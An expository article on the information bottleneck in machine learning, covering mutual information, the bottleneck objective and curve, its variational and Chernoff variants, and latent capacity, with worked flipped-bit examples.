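# The information bottleneck: compression, prediction and the capacity of a learned representation

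## Mutual information, learned representations and the generalisation gap

The information bottleneck is a principle about what a good summary of data should keep. To predict a target Y, such as the name of an animal, from an input X, such as a photograph of it, a system builds a representation T, an internal summary of X. According to the principle, the best T keeps as much information as possible about Y and as little as possible about X, both measured in bits. Naftali Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek proposed the principle in 1999. In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used it to argue that deep neural networks do well on data outside their training set because they compress their inputs. Some later work supported that account and some refuted parts of it, as Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020) describe in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*.

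Judging the argument takes a small amount of information theory, and an exact sense of "does well on new data".

### Entropy, divergence and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. Claude Shannon introduced it to communication theory in 1948, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. For a variable X that takes the value x with probability p(x), it is

H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂ (1/p(x)).

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. Among all distributions over n outcomes, the uniform one has the highest entropy, log₂ n. If four outcomes have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, the entropy is 1.75 bits, which is also the average number of yes-or-no questions needed to identify the outcome when asking about the most likely ones first. Shannon proved that only this formula, up to the choice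 of unit, meets a few reasonable requirements for a measure of uncertainty. He did not rely on the proof, though, and thought the real justification for the definition was its usefulness.

Conditional entropy, H(Y|X), is the average uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. It equals the entropy of Y given each value of X, averaged over the distribution of X. Observing a particular value of X can increase uncertainty about Y, but the average never exceeds H(Y).

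The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x)).

The relative entropy D(P‖Q) is the average number of extra bits needed to describe outcomes from P with a code designed for Q. It is zero when P and Q agree and positive otherwise. It is not a distance, because D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P) can differ. If P is a fair coin and Q is a coin with two heads, D(Q‖P) is 1 bit, but D(P‖Q) is infinite because Q gives tails probability zero.

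Mutual information applies this divergence to a pair of variables. It compares how X and Y actually occur together with how they would occur if they were independent:

I(X;Y) = D(p(x,y) ‖ p(x)p(y)) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

The middle expression is usually the easiest to interpret. It gives mutual information as the uncertainty about Y that knowing X removes. Mutual information is symmetric in X and Y, and it is zero exactly when they are independent.

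Suppose X is a fair bit, and Y equals X with probability 0.9 and is the opposite bit with probability 0.1. Y is also a fair bit, so H(Y) = 1 bit. Given X, the two values of Y have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, so H(Y|X) = 0.1 log₂ 10 + 0.9 log₂ (10/9) = 0.332 + 0.137 = 0.469 bits. The mutual information is therefore I(X;Y) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. The divergence between the joint distribution and the product of the marginals gives the same answer. The two pairs in which X and Y agree have probability 0.45 each and the two in which they disagree have probability 0.05 each, while independence would give every pair 0.25, so the divergence is 0.9 log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 log₂ 0.2 = 0.531 bits.

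That may look low for an input that gives the right answer nine times in ten. Shannon discussed a similar case, a channel that carries 1,000 random binary digits a second and gets one in a hundred wrong. Its true rate is 919 bits a second, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong, and this uncertainty removes 0.081 bits per digit. Simply subtracting the ten errors would give 990. The same method would give 500 bits a second for a channel of pure noise, which gets half its digits right by chance but transmits no information.

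Xie's *Lecture 4*, from an information theory course at Duke University, proves Fano's inequality, which uses the remaining uncertainty, H(Y|X), to set a lower bound on the error rate of any guess. For a binary target, the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability equal to the error rate must be at least H(Y|X). In the example, H(Y|X) is 0.469 bits, so every rule errs at least 10% of the time. Guessing Y = X errs exactly that often.

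### Encoder, decoder and the data-processing inequality

The encoder is the part of a model that turns X into T, and the decoder is the part that predicts Y from T. In a neural network any hidden layer can serve as T, with the layers before it as the encoder and the layers after it as the decoder. The encoder may be a fixed function or may involve chance, for instance by adding noise. In general it is a conditional distribution p(t|x), and the three variables then have the joint distribution

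p(x,y,t) = p(x,y) p(t|x).

The last factor contains no y, so the representation T depends on the target Y only through the input X. Given X, T and Y are independent, which information theorists write as the Markov chain Y–X–T.

Training gives the encoder access to Y in the sense that the labels help to set its weights. But once the weights are fixed, T for a new input depends only on that input and perhaps some noise. How much the weights depend on the training labels is a separate quantity, and it matters for overfitting.

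The chain has a consequence called the data-processing inequality:

I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y).

No encoder can produce a representation with more information about the target than the input had. Xie's gloss is that "no clever manipulation of the data can improve inference". The proof needs one more quantity, the conditional mutual information I(T;Y|X), which is the mutual information between T and Y among cases that share the same X, averaged over X. The information that X and T jointly carry about Y splits up in two ways:

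I(X,T;Y) = I(X;Y) + I(T;Y|X) = I(T;Y) + I(X;Y|T).

Because of the Markov chain, T provides no information about Y beyond what X provides, so I(T;Y|X) = 0. The chain rule for mutual information then gives I(X;Y) = I(T;Y) + I(X;Y|T). Since I(X;Y|T) is never negative, I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y). The loss is I(X;Y|T), the information about the target that the input still provides once T is known. The same argument from the other end of the chain gives I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;T), so a representation cannot carry more bits about the target than it carries about the input.

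Suppose the encoder in the example is noisy, and T is the opposite of X with probability 0.1. Then T differs from Y when exactly one of the two flips happens, which has probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. A binary variable with probabilities 0.18 and 0.82 has an entropy of 0.680 bits, so I(T;Y) = 1 − 0.680 = 0.320 bits, down from 0.531. No decoder can recover the missing 0.211 bits from T alone.

The data processing inequality implies that no layer of a deep network can add information about the label, but layers can put the existing information into a form that a simple decoder can read. Mutual information does not measure this improvement, because it does not change under any reversible relabelling of the values. For example, if every photograph in a collection is encrypted with the same reversible cipher, the scrambled images have exactly as much mutual information with their labels as the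 originals, though an ordinary classifier would be unable to classify them.

### Sufficient statistics

Some encoders keep all the information that X carries about Y, so that I(T;Y) = I(X;Y). T is then a sufficient statistic of X for Y, which means that someone who knows T learns nothing more about Y from seeing X. The statistician Ronald Fisher introduced sufficiency around 1920, long before information theory.

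The standard example is a coin of unknown bias, where Y is the bias, X is the full record of ten tosses and T is the number of heads. Xie shows that T is sufficient because, once the number of heads is known, every ordering of the heads and tails is equally likely, whatever the bias. The order therefore contains no evidence about the bias.

The full record of tosses is also sufficient, as is the number of heads together with the result of the first toss. The number of heads alone can be computed from either of these. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy define a minimal sufficient statistic as one that is a function of every other sufficient statistic. It discards everything that can be dropped without losing information about the parameter. The record of ten tosses has 1,024 possible values and can take up to 10 bits to store, while the count has eleven possible values and never needs more than log₂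 11, or about 3.5 bits on average. Compressing further loses information. Recording only which side came up more often, for example, treats six heads and ten heads alike, although they suggest rather different coins.

Ideally, the information bottleneck would produce a minimal sufficient statistic, which keeps all of the relevant information and as little else as possible. Such statistics are seldom small. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy point out that, outside the exponential family of distributions (which includes coin tosses and the normal distribution), the dimension of a sufficient statistic grows with the sample size. In the flipped-bit example, X has only two values and they favour different values of Y, so the minimal sufficient statistic is X itself, which takes a full bit to store 0.531 bits of relevant information. A designer limited to half a bit therefore cannot use a sufficient statistic,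 but can use the bottleneck to trade off the number of bits stored against the relevant information kept.

### Training loss, expected loss and the generalisation gap

All of this assumes that the joint distribution of X and Y is known. A learning algorithm has only a training set S of n pairs sampled from that distribution, and must use it to choose a model w. A loss function scores the model on one example. The loss may be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, or it may be the log loss, log₂(1/q), where q is the probability the model gave to the correct answer.

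The training loss is the average loss over the n training examples. The expected loss, or population risk, is the average loss over new examples from the same distribution, and researchers estimate it with test examples that they kept out of training. The difference between the two is the generalisation gap. As *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments* (2024) puts the identity,

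expected loss = training loss + generalisation gap.

The lowest expected log loss that any decoder can reach from T is H(Y|T), which equals H(Y) − I(T;Y), so the relevant information I(T;Y) limits how low the expected loss can go. In the example, this minimum is 0.469 bits for a decoder with access to X and 0.680 bits for one with only the noisy T. A decoder whose probabilities are off has a higher expected loss, and the excess is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and its own. Relevant information does not by itself determine the generalisation gap, and much of the dispute about compression is over what does.

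If a model is fixed before anyone looks at the data, its training loss is an unbiased estimate of its expected loss, so the generalisation gap is zero on average. This no longer holds after training, because the algorithm picks the model for its low loss on the n training examples. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) describes overfitting as an excessive dependence of the trained parameters on the particular training set. The Dive into Deep Learning chapter *Model Selection, Underfitting and Overfitting* gives the example of a search for genetic markers of dementia. Even hundreds of thousands of medical records are a finite sample, which can contain associations that do not hold for other people.

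The gap is easy to compute for three models in a variant of the flipped-bit example, where each input bit comes with a serial number that never repeats. The first model stores every training example's serial number and label in a table. It makes no training errors, but new serial numbers are not in the table, so it has to guess on new examples and errs half the time, which gives a gap of 0.5. The second ignores the serial number and predicts that Y equals the input bit. It errs on about 10% of both training and new examples, so its gap is close to zero. The third always answers 0. It errs about half the time on both, so its gap is also close to zero, although its predictions are useless. A small gap therefore isn't enough to make a model useful.

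That model underfits, and the lookup table overfits. Textbooks traditionally show both failures on a single U-shaped curve of test error against model capacity. Capacity here means the richness of the set of functions the model can represent, which grows, for example, as one moves from straight lines to polynomials of higher degree. It is different from latent capacity, the number of bits that T can carry. When capacity is low, the model is too simple to capture the pattern, and training and test error are both high. Both fall as capacity grows. Past some point the model begins to fit accidents of the sample, and test error rises again because the gap between test and training error widens faster than training error falls.

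Statisticians explain the two arms with bias and variance. Bias is the error that would remain after averaging the models fitted to many different training sets, and variance is how much the fitted model changes from one training set to the next. Extra capacity lowers bias and, on the classical account, raises variance. The practical advice is to look for a model with "neither too little nor too much capacity" (*Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, 2020).

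Large neural networks are not always built according to this advice and often do well anyway, which is why *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff: Textbooks Need an Update* (2019) calls for a revision. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (2018) keeps the U-shaped curve but extends it past the capacity at which a model fits its training data exactly, where test error can start to fall a second time. The classical curve is the starting point for treating underfitting and overfitting in terms of information, and a later section compares it with these results.

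## The bottleneck objective and its trade-off curve

Someone who needs only the words of a recorded conversation can store a transcript, which takes up far less space than the recording. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, used this example to show a gap in rate-distortion theory, the standard theory of lossy compression. That theory gives the fewest bits that describe a signal to within a permitted average distortion, but it requires a measure of distortion to be chosen first, and that choice determines which features of the signal count. For speech, nobody knows the right measure. They proposed using a second variable, the target Y, to determine which features are relevant. The speaker's accent, for example, is mostly irrelevant if Y is the transcript but worth keeping if Y is the speaker's name.

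They look for the encoder p(t|x) that minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y).

The input information, I(X;T), is the number of bits T contains about the input. It can be smaller than the entropy of T, because a noisy encoder also adds random bits to T that are unrelated to X. The relevant information, I(T;Y), is the number of bits T contains about the target. In the objective, one extra bit of relevant information offsets β extra bits of input information. At β = 0 the best T is a constant, and as β grows the best T becomes more detailed. Many later papers put the weight on I(X;T) instead, so their parameter is 1/β.

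The two terms overlap. Since T depends on Y only through X, the chain rule gives I(X;T) = I(T;Y) + I(X;T|Y), where I(X;T|Y) is the surplus information, the bits kept about the input that are no help in predicting the target. The objective is therefore the same as

I(X;T|Y) − (β − 1) I(T;Y).

If β is 1 or less, the objective can't go below zero, and an empty T already attains zero. Keeping any information in T can be worthwhile only if β is above 1.

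### The bottleneck curve and the flipped bit

The bottleneck curve gives the maximum relevant information attainable at each level of input information. It starts at the origin and never rises above the diagonal, because T cannot carry more bits about Y than about X. It levels off at I(X;Y), which it first reaches when T is a minimal sufficient statistic. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy trace the underlying problem to a 1975 paper by Witsenhausen and Wyner, who needed it for a different purpose.

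The curve is also concave. Suppose encoder A achieves one point on it and encoder B another. If we use A for a random fraction of the inputs and B for the rest, and record in T which encoder was used, both kinds of information equal the corresponding weighted averages of their values under A and B. Every point on the straight line between the two points is therefore attainable, so the curve cannot lie below that line.

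For a given β, the objective reaches its minimum where the slope of the curve equals 1/β. One more bit of input information adds 1 to the objective, and the relevant information that comes with it subtracts β times the slope. Keeping more bits therefore lowers the objective as long as the slope is above 1/β.

In the flipped-bit example, X is a fair bit and Y is the opposite bit with probability 0.1. Zaidi, Estella Aguerri and Shamai (2020), in *On the Information Bottleneck Problems*, give the solution in closed form. The best T is itself a flipped copy of X, with a flip probability q that depends on β. If h(q) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability q, then

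I(X;T) = 1 − h(q) and I(T;Y) = 1 − h(0.1 + 0.8q),

because T and Y disagree with probability 0.1(1 − q) + 0.9q. Setting the slope equal to 1/β gives the β for which each q is best:

| Flip probability q | β | I(X;T) in bits | I(T;Y) in bits | Surplus in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (T empty) | 1.56 or less | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.60 | 0.119 | 0.075 | 0.044 |
| 0.2 | 1.66 | 0.278 | 0.173 | 0.105 |
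| 0.1 | 1.81 | 0.531 | 0.320 | 0.211 |
| 0.05 | 2.03 | 0.714 | 0.416 | 0.298 |
| 0.01 | 2.72 | 0.919 | 0.506 | 0.413 |
| 0 (T = X) | limit as β grows | 1 | 0.531 | 0.469 |

The noisy encoder from the previous section, with q = 0.1, is the best one for β = 1.81. Its score is 0.531 − 1.81 × 0.320 = −0.048, while an empty T scores 0 and an exact copy of X scores +0.039.

The threshold of 1.56 comes from the slope of the curve at the origin. A very noisy T has q = 1/2 − e for a small e, and it disagrees with Y with probability 1/2 − 0.8e. Near 1/2, the quantity 1 − h(q) is proportional to the square of the distance from 1/2, so the relevant information is 0.8² = 0.64 times the input information. The curve is concave, so no T can have more than 0.64 bits of relevant information per bit of input information. If β is below 1/0.64 = 1.5625, β times the relevant information is less than the input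 information for any T that carries information, so the best T carries none. Raising β from 1.56 to 1.81 increases the input information from zero to more than half a bit, so someone tuning β by hand could easily skip most of the curve.

### The self-consistent equations

Tishby and colleagues found the form of the best encoder by setting the derivative of the objective to zero, with the constraint that the probabilities p(t|x) add up to 1 for each x. The result is three equations that must hold together:

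p(t|x) = p(t) 2^(−β D(p(y|x)‖p(y|t))) / Z(x,β),

p(t) = Σₓ p(x) p(t|x),

p(y|t) = Σₓ p(y|x) p(t|x) p(x) / p(t).

The factor Z(x,β) only makes the probabilities add up to 1. The last two equations compute, from the encoder and the data, how often each value t occurs and what it implies about the target. The first equation assigns x to a value t with high probability if t is common and if the predictions p(y|t) are close to the predictions p(y|x) that one would make from x itself. Inputs with the same implications for Y are therefore encoded the same way, however different they look. The Kullback–Leibler divergence in the exponent serves as the distortion measure from rate-distortion theory, but here it follows from the decision to measure relevance by mutual information rather than being chosen separately.

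The flipped bit satisfies the equations when β = 1.81 and q = 0.1. The input x = 0 gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for the two values of Y, and t = 0 gives 0.82 and 0.18. The divergence from x = 0 to t = 0 is 0.036 bits, and to t = 1 it is 1.786 bits. Multiplying the difference, 1.750, by 1.81 gives 3.17, and 2^3.17 is about 9. So the encoder must send 0 to 0 nine times as often as to 1, which it does when q = 0.1.

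These equations define p(t|x) in terms of distributions that themselves depend on p(t|x), so they cannot be evaluated directly. Tishby and colleagues solve them by iteration, as in the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, a standard method for computing rate-distortion functions. They start from any encoder, compute p(t) and p(y|t), use these to compute a new encoder, and repeat. In the flipped-bit example, if the flip probability q starts at 0.3 and β = 1.81, it goes to 0.277, 0.253 and 0.229, and continues towards 0.1. With β = 1.5, it rises from 0.3 to 0.311 and eventually to 0.5, where T carries no information about X.

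Each update lowers the same quantity, which has a lower bound, so the 1999 paper argues that the iteration converges. It adds that the limit need not be unique, because the quantity is convex in each of the three distributions separately but not in all of them at once. Zaidi and colleagues warn that the procedure may reach only a local optimum. *The Information Bottleneck's Ordinary Differential Equation* (2023) likewise treats the equations as necessary but not sufficient for an optimum, since some solutions fall short of the curve. For example, the empty T solves the equations at every β, including β = 1.81, where it isn't optimal. If every t gives the same distribution over Y, all the divergences in the first equation are equal, so the next encoder is empty too.

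### Lossy compression under log loss

Goldfeld and Polyanskiy give the objective an operational meaning through the problem of remote source coding. Without this interpretation, the objective looks like a reasonable but arbitrary combination of two quantities. In remote source coding, an encoder compresses a long block of n inputs into a message of nR bits. From the message, a decoder produces a probability distribution for each of the n targets, and these predictions are scored by log loss. The goal is to find how small the rate R can be while keeping the average loss below some level D.

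Averaging the log loss over the possible targets of an input x gives an ordinary distortion between x and the predicted distribution, so rate-distortion theory applies and the smallest rate is a minimum of mutual information. For each message, the best prediction is the true distribution of Y given that message, and the expected loss over all messages is then the conditional entropy H(Y|T). The smallest rate is therefore the minimum of I(X;T) over encoders with H(Y|T) ≤ D. Since H(Y|T) = H(Y) − I(T;Y), this is the bottleneck problem with the relevant information I(T;Y) required to be at least H(Y) − D.

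For the flipped bit, a rate of 0.531 bits per input is enough for an average log loss of 0.680 bits. Storing 53.1% of the inputs exactly and discarding the rest uses the same rate but gives a loss of 0.718 bits. Most of the saving depends on encoding long blocks of inputs together. A single T with q = 0.1 still takes one binary digit to write down, and a neural network that encodes inputs one at a time does no block coding. For such a network, I(X;T) is a lower limit on the storage that a more efficient scheme would need.

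### The variational version

The iterative algorithm needs the full joint distribution of X and Y and a sum over every possible input, which is feasible for small tables but not for photographs. In 2016 Alemi, Fischer, Dillon and Murphy proposed the *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, which replaces the objective with a bound that a neural network can minimise by gradient descent. The objective is hard to compute directly because p(y|t) and p(t) both depend on all the inputs that could have produced t, so the method substitutes a tractable distribution for each.

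For the prediction term, a decoder network q(y|t) takes the place of p(y|t). As the previous section noted, the decoder's expected log loss, E[log₂ 1/q(Y|T)], is H(Y|T) plus the average divergence between p(y|t) and q(y|t). It is therefore at least H(Y|T), and so

I(T;Y) ≥ H(Y) − E[log₂ 1/q(Y|T)].

For the compression term, a fixed distribution r(t), usually a standard normal, takes the place of p(t). The input information is the average divergence between p(t|x) and p(t), and changing the reference distribution can only increase that average:

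I(X;T) = E[D(p(t|x)‖r(t))] − D(p(t)‖r(t)) ≤ E[D(p(t|x)‖r(t))].

The first bound puts a floor under the term that the objective subtracts, and the second puts a ceiling on the term that it adds. Together they give an upper bound on the whole objective. H(Y) does not depend on the model and drops out, and dividing by β leaves the training loss

E[log₂ 1/q(Y|T)] + (1/β) E[D(p(t|x)‖r(t))].

This loss is the ordinary log loss of a classifier plus a penalty for each bit by which the encoding of an input departs from r(t). Usually, the encoder network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for each coordinate of T, and the program samples T by scaling and shifting standard normal noise so that gradients can pass back through the sampling step. Each coordinate then adds a penalty of ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). The penalty is zero when the mean is 0 and the variance is 1 for every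 input, and the coordinate then carries no information about X.

The bound is exact only if the decoder matches p(y|t) and r(t) matches p(t). If r(t) differs from p(t), the penalty exceeds the input information by D(p(t)‖r(t)), so two networks with the same penalty may keep different amounts of information about their inputs. In practice, the expectations are estimated by averaging over the training examples.

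### When the label is a function of the input

The label is noisy in the flipped-bit example, but in many classification problems it is a function of the input, Y = f(X), as when each photograph has one correct label. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios*, showed that the method behaves quite differently in this case. They point out that most training sets meet this condition even if the underlying labels are noisy, because each input usually occurs only once and so has only one recorded label.

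The relevant information I(T;Y) cannot exceed I(X;T) or H(Y). When Y = f(X), some encoders reach these limits. Let T equal the correct label with probability α and a blank symbol otherwise. This T contains nothing about the input except what it reveals about the label, so I(X;T) = I(T;Y) = αH(Y). As α goes from 0 to 1, the point (I(X;T), I(T;Y)) moves up the diagonal from the origin to the corner where both quantities equal H(Y). Beyond the corner, keeping more information about the input cannot increase I(T;Y). The bottleneck curve is therefore two straight lines, with a slope of 1 up to the corner and 0 after it.

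On such a curve, sweeping β finds the two ends but misses every point between them. A T equal to the label has all the relevant information and no surplus, so it minimises I(X;T|Y) − (β − 1) I(T;Y) for every β above 1. At β = 1 every point on the diagonal ties, and below 1 the best T is empty. If the aim is only to reach the corner, any β above 1 will do.

Kolchinsky and colleagues confirmed this on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, using a network with a noisy two-unit bottleneck layer. Over a range of β they found only three kinds of solution: one that kept the label information and a lot of surplus, with I(X;T) at about 8 nats; one at the corner of the curve; and one that had collapsed and kept no information about the input. The collapse came at a β of about 2.2 rather than 1, which they attributed to practical details of the optimisation.

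Their repair is to square the compression term, which in the present notation means minimising

I(X;T)² − β I(T;Y).

The squared compression term grows at a rate of 2 I(X;T) per bit, which rises as T keeps more information, so each β again gives one point on the curve. On the diagonal, the minimum is at I(X;T) = β/2. With ten equally likely digits, H(Y) is 3.32 bits, so T keeps 1 bit at β = 2 and 2 bits at β = 4, and any β from 6.64 up gives the corner. In the MNIST experiment, the squared objective recovered intermediate points, and the number of clusters in the bottleneck layer fell from ten to six, three and one as the penalty increased.

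Squaring restores control over the amount of compression but does not improve its quality. The T that blanks out the label at random also lies on the curve, and no measure based only on I(X;T) and I(T;Y) can distinguish it from a sensible grouping with the same two values, such as one that merges photographs of border collies with those of golden retrievers before merging either with teapots. The MNIST network could not produce the random-blank solution because its noise was Gaussian, but its groupings were no more meaningful. One three-cluster solution gave the digits 1 and 7 a cluster each and put the other eight digits in the third, and other runs with the same β grouped them differently.

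The same reasoning applies to the layers of a deep network. If the network classifies every example correctly, its last hidden layer determines the label, so H(Y|T) = 0 there. By the data-processing inequality, every earlier layer also has all H(Y) bits of relevant information. Layers can differ in how much surplus information they carry, but later layers cannot give up relevant information in exchange for compression. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had suggested in 2017 that they do, based on an artificial problem with noisy labels.

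When every label has a positive probability for every input, as in the flipped-bit example, the curve bends along its whole length and β works as intended. Kolchinsky and colleagues show that the problems persist in approximate form when the labels are only slightly noisy, with all the solutions close to the corner. They are therefore worst on the clean, high-accuracy classification benchmarks that researchers most often use to test bottleneck ideas.

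### Whether relevant information measures predictive success

Relevant information equals the amount by which T lowers the best attainable log loss on a single example. Zaidi and colleagues cite a result by Painsky and Wornell that, in binary classification, minimising log loss also minimises an upper bound on any smooth, convex loss whose expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. But log loss on one example differs from both the error rate and the loss after many examples.

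Tang and Han (2026), in *Mutual Information Constrained Chernoff Bottleneck*, examined a case where the difference matters. A yes-or-no target Y stays fixed while many observations come in, each encoded separately, as when a set of sensors reports to a central station. With the best decision rule, the probability of error after n observations falls roughly as 2^(−nC). The exponent C is the Chernoff information between the distributions of T under the two values of Y:

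C = max over s from 0 to 1 of −log₂ Σₜ p(t|Y=0)^s p(t|Y=1)^(1−s).

For the flipped bit, the maximum is at s = 1/2 and equals 0.737 bits for X and 0.380 bits for the noisy T with q = 0.1. Someone who receives T therefore needs almost twice as many observations as someone who receives X to reach the same small error, although T has lost only 40% of the relevant information.

The Chernoff bottleneck keeps the limit on I(X;T) but maximises C instead of I(T;Y). The two objectives often agree closely. When they disagree, the ordinary bottleneck encoder has lower log loss for a single observation, but the Chernoff encoder has lower error and lower log loss once there are enough observations. Unlike the bottleneck curve, the curve of maximum C against the limit on I(X;T) is not always concave. For a bit flipped with probability 0.001, the whole curve lies below the straight line between its end points.

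Tang and Han built a small example in which one of four input symbols is 145 times as likely when Y = 1 as when Y = 0. They gave the Chernoff encoder and the ordinary bottleneck encoder very tight budgets, from 0.024 to 0.19 bits per observation. Both in effect learned to raise an alarm. The Chernoff encoder raised it rarely and only for that symbol. The bottleneck encoder raised it more often and for other symbols too, so each alarm was only 2.8 to 4.6 times as likely under Y = 1. The bottleneck encoder's frequent, weak alarms are better for a decision after one observation, but the Chernoff encoder's rare, decisive alarms are better after many. At the tightest budget, the bottleneck encoder had the lower error up to the 23rd observation, but it needed 228 observations to reach 1% error, while the Chernoff encoder needed 180.

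Higher relevant information also does not guarantee fewer errors on small samples. When the example was changed so that Y was 0 nine times in ten, the Chernoff encoder made fewer errors from the first observation, although its relevant information was lower. An observation can shift the odds, and so count as information, without shifting them far enough to change the decision. The example was chosen for its extreme likelihood ratios, and the paper notes that the two encoders nearly coincide when the ratios are moderate. The ordinary objective suits a classifier that makes one prediction per input and whose probabilities matter, but a system that pools many separately compressed observations should maximise a different quantity.

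### Separating the representation from the rate control

Each β needs its own encoder, and with neural networks that usually means a new training run. In *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?*, Tavakoli and Bose (2026) asked which part of the solution has to depend on β. When X and Y are jointly Gaussian, the known solution already implied that the encoder can use a fixed set of directions in the input, with β affecting only how strongly T amplifies each one. They studied whether other problems split in the same way, into a fixed representation F(X) and a small compressor for each β that turns F(X) into T.

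The condition is that F(X) must be a sufficient statistic, so that

I(X;Y|F(X)) = 0.

If this holds, the split does not worsen the best achievable objective at any β. Any encoder that works on X directly can be averaged, for each value of F, over all the inputs that share that value. The averaged encoder depends only on F(X). Inputs with the same F have the same distribution of labels, so averaging leaves the joint distribution of T and Y, and therefore I(T;Y), unchanged. Averaging also cannot increase the input information, so the averaged encoder scores at least as well as the original.

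A noisy version of exclusive-or illustrates the theorem. X consists of two fair bits, and Y records whether they agree, with an error one time in ten. Let F(X) be whether the bits actually agree. F(X) is sufficient, so the compressor only has to solve the flipped-bit problem, where only the compressor's flip probability depends on β. But Tavakoli and Bose prove that a compressor that adds Gaussian noise to F(X), instead of flipping it at random as the optimum does, is suboptimal at every β above 1.5625, even though F(X) is sufficient.

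When F(X) is not quite sufficient, the deficit ε = I(X;Y|F(X)) bounds the loss. For a finite set of inputs, the worst loss over all values of β is at least ε. For a finite set of labels, it is at most a function of ε that shrinks to zero as ε does. But with ten classes, a deficit of only 0.009 nats allows a loss of up to 0.39 nats, which is more than the total loss of many digit classifiers. The theorem also doesn't require F to be simple. F(X) = X is always sufficient, but it leaves all the work to the compressor.

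The experiments used four sets of small images and eight values of β from 2 to 200. For each data set, one network for F was trained with ordinary log loss and frozen, and then a small compressor and decoder were fitted for each β. Averaged over all eight values, this pipeline classified 65.6% of test images correctly, compared with 57.3% for variational bottleneck networks trained from scratch at each β, and took about half the training time. Most of the advantage came from the strongest compression, where the networks trained from scratch tended towards a T that carried no information. However, the same β gave the two methods different rates. At equal measured rates, the networks trained from scratch had the lower log loss above roughly 3 nats, and their probabilities were better calibrated on average. A single network that receives β as an input also had a lower average log loss than the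 frozen pipeline, with an accuracy of 60.9%.

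## Latent capacity: the number of dimensions and the number of bits

The trade-off parameter β controls how much information a representation T keeps, but someone building a neural network usually starts by choosing the width of the layer that produces T. This width is the latent dimension, the number of coordinates in T. The latent capacity is the largest number of bits T can carry. It depends on both the latent dimension and how finely a decoder can distinguish the values of each coordinate, so a narrow layer can have a larger capacity than a wide one.

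### Capacity with limited precision and with noise

If T has d coordinates and the computer stores each one in b bits, T has at most 2^(db) different values. Its entropy is then at most db bits, and I(X;T) cannot exceed the entropy of T, so

I(X;T) ≤ d·b bits.

An encoder reaches this limit only if it uses all the values equally often and adds no randomness. 32-bit floating-point numbers usually carry less than 32 bits. *GILBO* (2018), a paper on generative models, gives the example of a number drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, which carries 26 bits when rounded to this format. The sign accounts for 1 bit, the fraction for 23, and the exponent for only 2 on average, because most exponents belong to numbers outside the range or very close to zero.

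Noise limits capacity in a different way. Let the signal-to-noise ratio, SNR, be the variance of a coordinate's signal divided by the variance of the Gaussian noise added to it. For a Gaussian signal, the formula in Goldfeld and Polyanskiy gives half the logarithm of the noisy coordinate's variance divided by the noise variance, which is ½ log₂(1 + SNR). No other signal of the same variance carries more, because the normal distribution has the highest entropy for a given variance. For d coordinates with a fixed average SNR, the limit is therefore

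I(X;T) ≤ (d/2) log₂(1 + SNR).

With an SNR of 15, each coordinate carries at most 2 bits. Its standard deviation is then four times that of the noise, which allows roughly four distinguishable levels. At high SNR, adding one bit per coordinate requires about four times the SNR, whereas doubling the number of coordinates at the same SNR doubles the capacity.

| Latent dimension | Each coordinate | Latent capacity in bits |
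|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16-bit number | 16 |
| 8 | 2-bit number | 16 |
| 2 | noisy, SNR 1,023 | 10 |
| 10 | noisy, SNR 15 | 20 |
| 100 | noisy, SNR 0.1 | 6.9 |

A hundred very noisy coordinates can carry less information than two clean ones. These figures are upper limits, and a trained encoder may use only a small part of its capacity.

### A one-number code that memorises the training set

Designers often make T small so that the network has to learn general patterns instead of individual examples. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), in the *Autoencoders* chapter of *Deep Learning*, describe how this can fail. An autoencoder learns to reproduce its input X from T. In their thought experiment, T has a single coordinate, but the encoder and decoder are very powerful. The encoder maps training example i to the code i, and the decoder maps i back to that example. The network reconstructs every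 training example perfectly but learns nothing useful about the distribution the examples came from.

Identifying one of 50,000 training examples takes log₂ 50,000 = 15.6 bits, so a single 16-bit number is enough. The code is the same length whether the examples are thumbnails or feature films, because the decoder's weights hold the content. If the task is instead to predict one of ten labels, the decoder has to store only 50,000 labels, which take at most about 166,000 bits, while a million 32-bit weights take up 32 million bits. Given a new input, the encoder still produces some number, and the decoder returns whatever it has stored under that number. Limiting T to 16 bits per input therefore does not stop a network from memorising its training set, because the limit does not apply to what the weights store.

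Goodfellow and his co-authors add that this scenario "does not occur in practice". *How Much Training Data is Memorized in Overparameterized Autoencoders?* (2023) reports that a perfect fit to the training data usually requires more latent dimensions than training examples, which here would mean over 50,000 coordinates rather than one.

Milder forms of memorisation occur with small representations. *Rate-Regularization and Generalization in VAEs* (2019) studied variational autoencoders, which add noise to T and penalise its information much as the variational bottleneck does. In theory, the best decoder of unlimited capacity outputs a weighted average of the training examples. The trained three-layer models came close to this, and often reconstructed a new image as the most similar training image. One-layer models did not, so memorisation depended on the capacity of the networks around T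 as well as on T itself.

### Infinite and constant mutual information

Both capacity formulas assume limited precision or noise. Theoretical work on neural networks often assumes neither, treating each activation as an exact real number and the whole network as a fixed function. The input information I(X;T) is then useless as a measure of compression.

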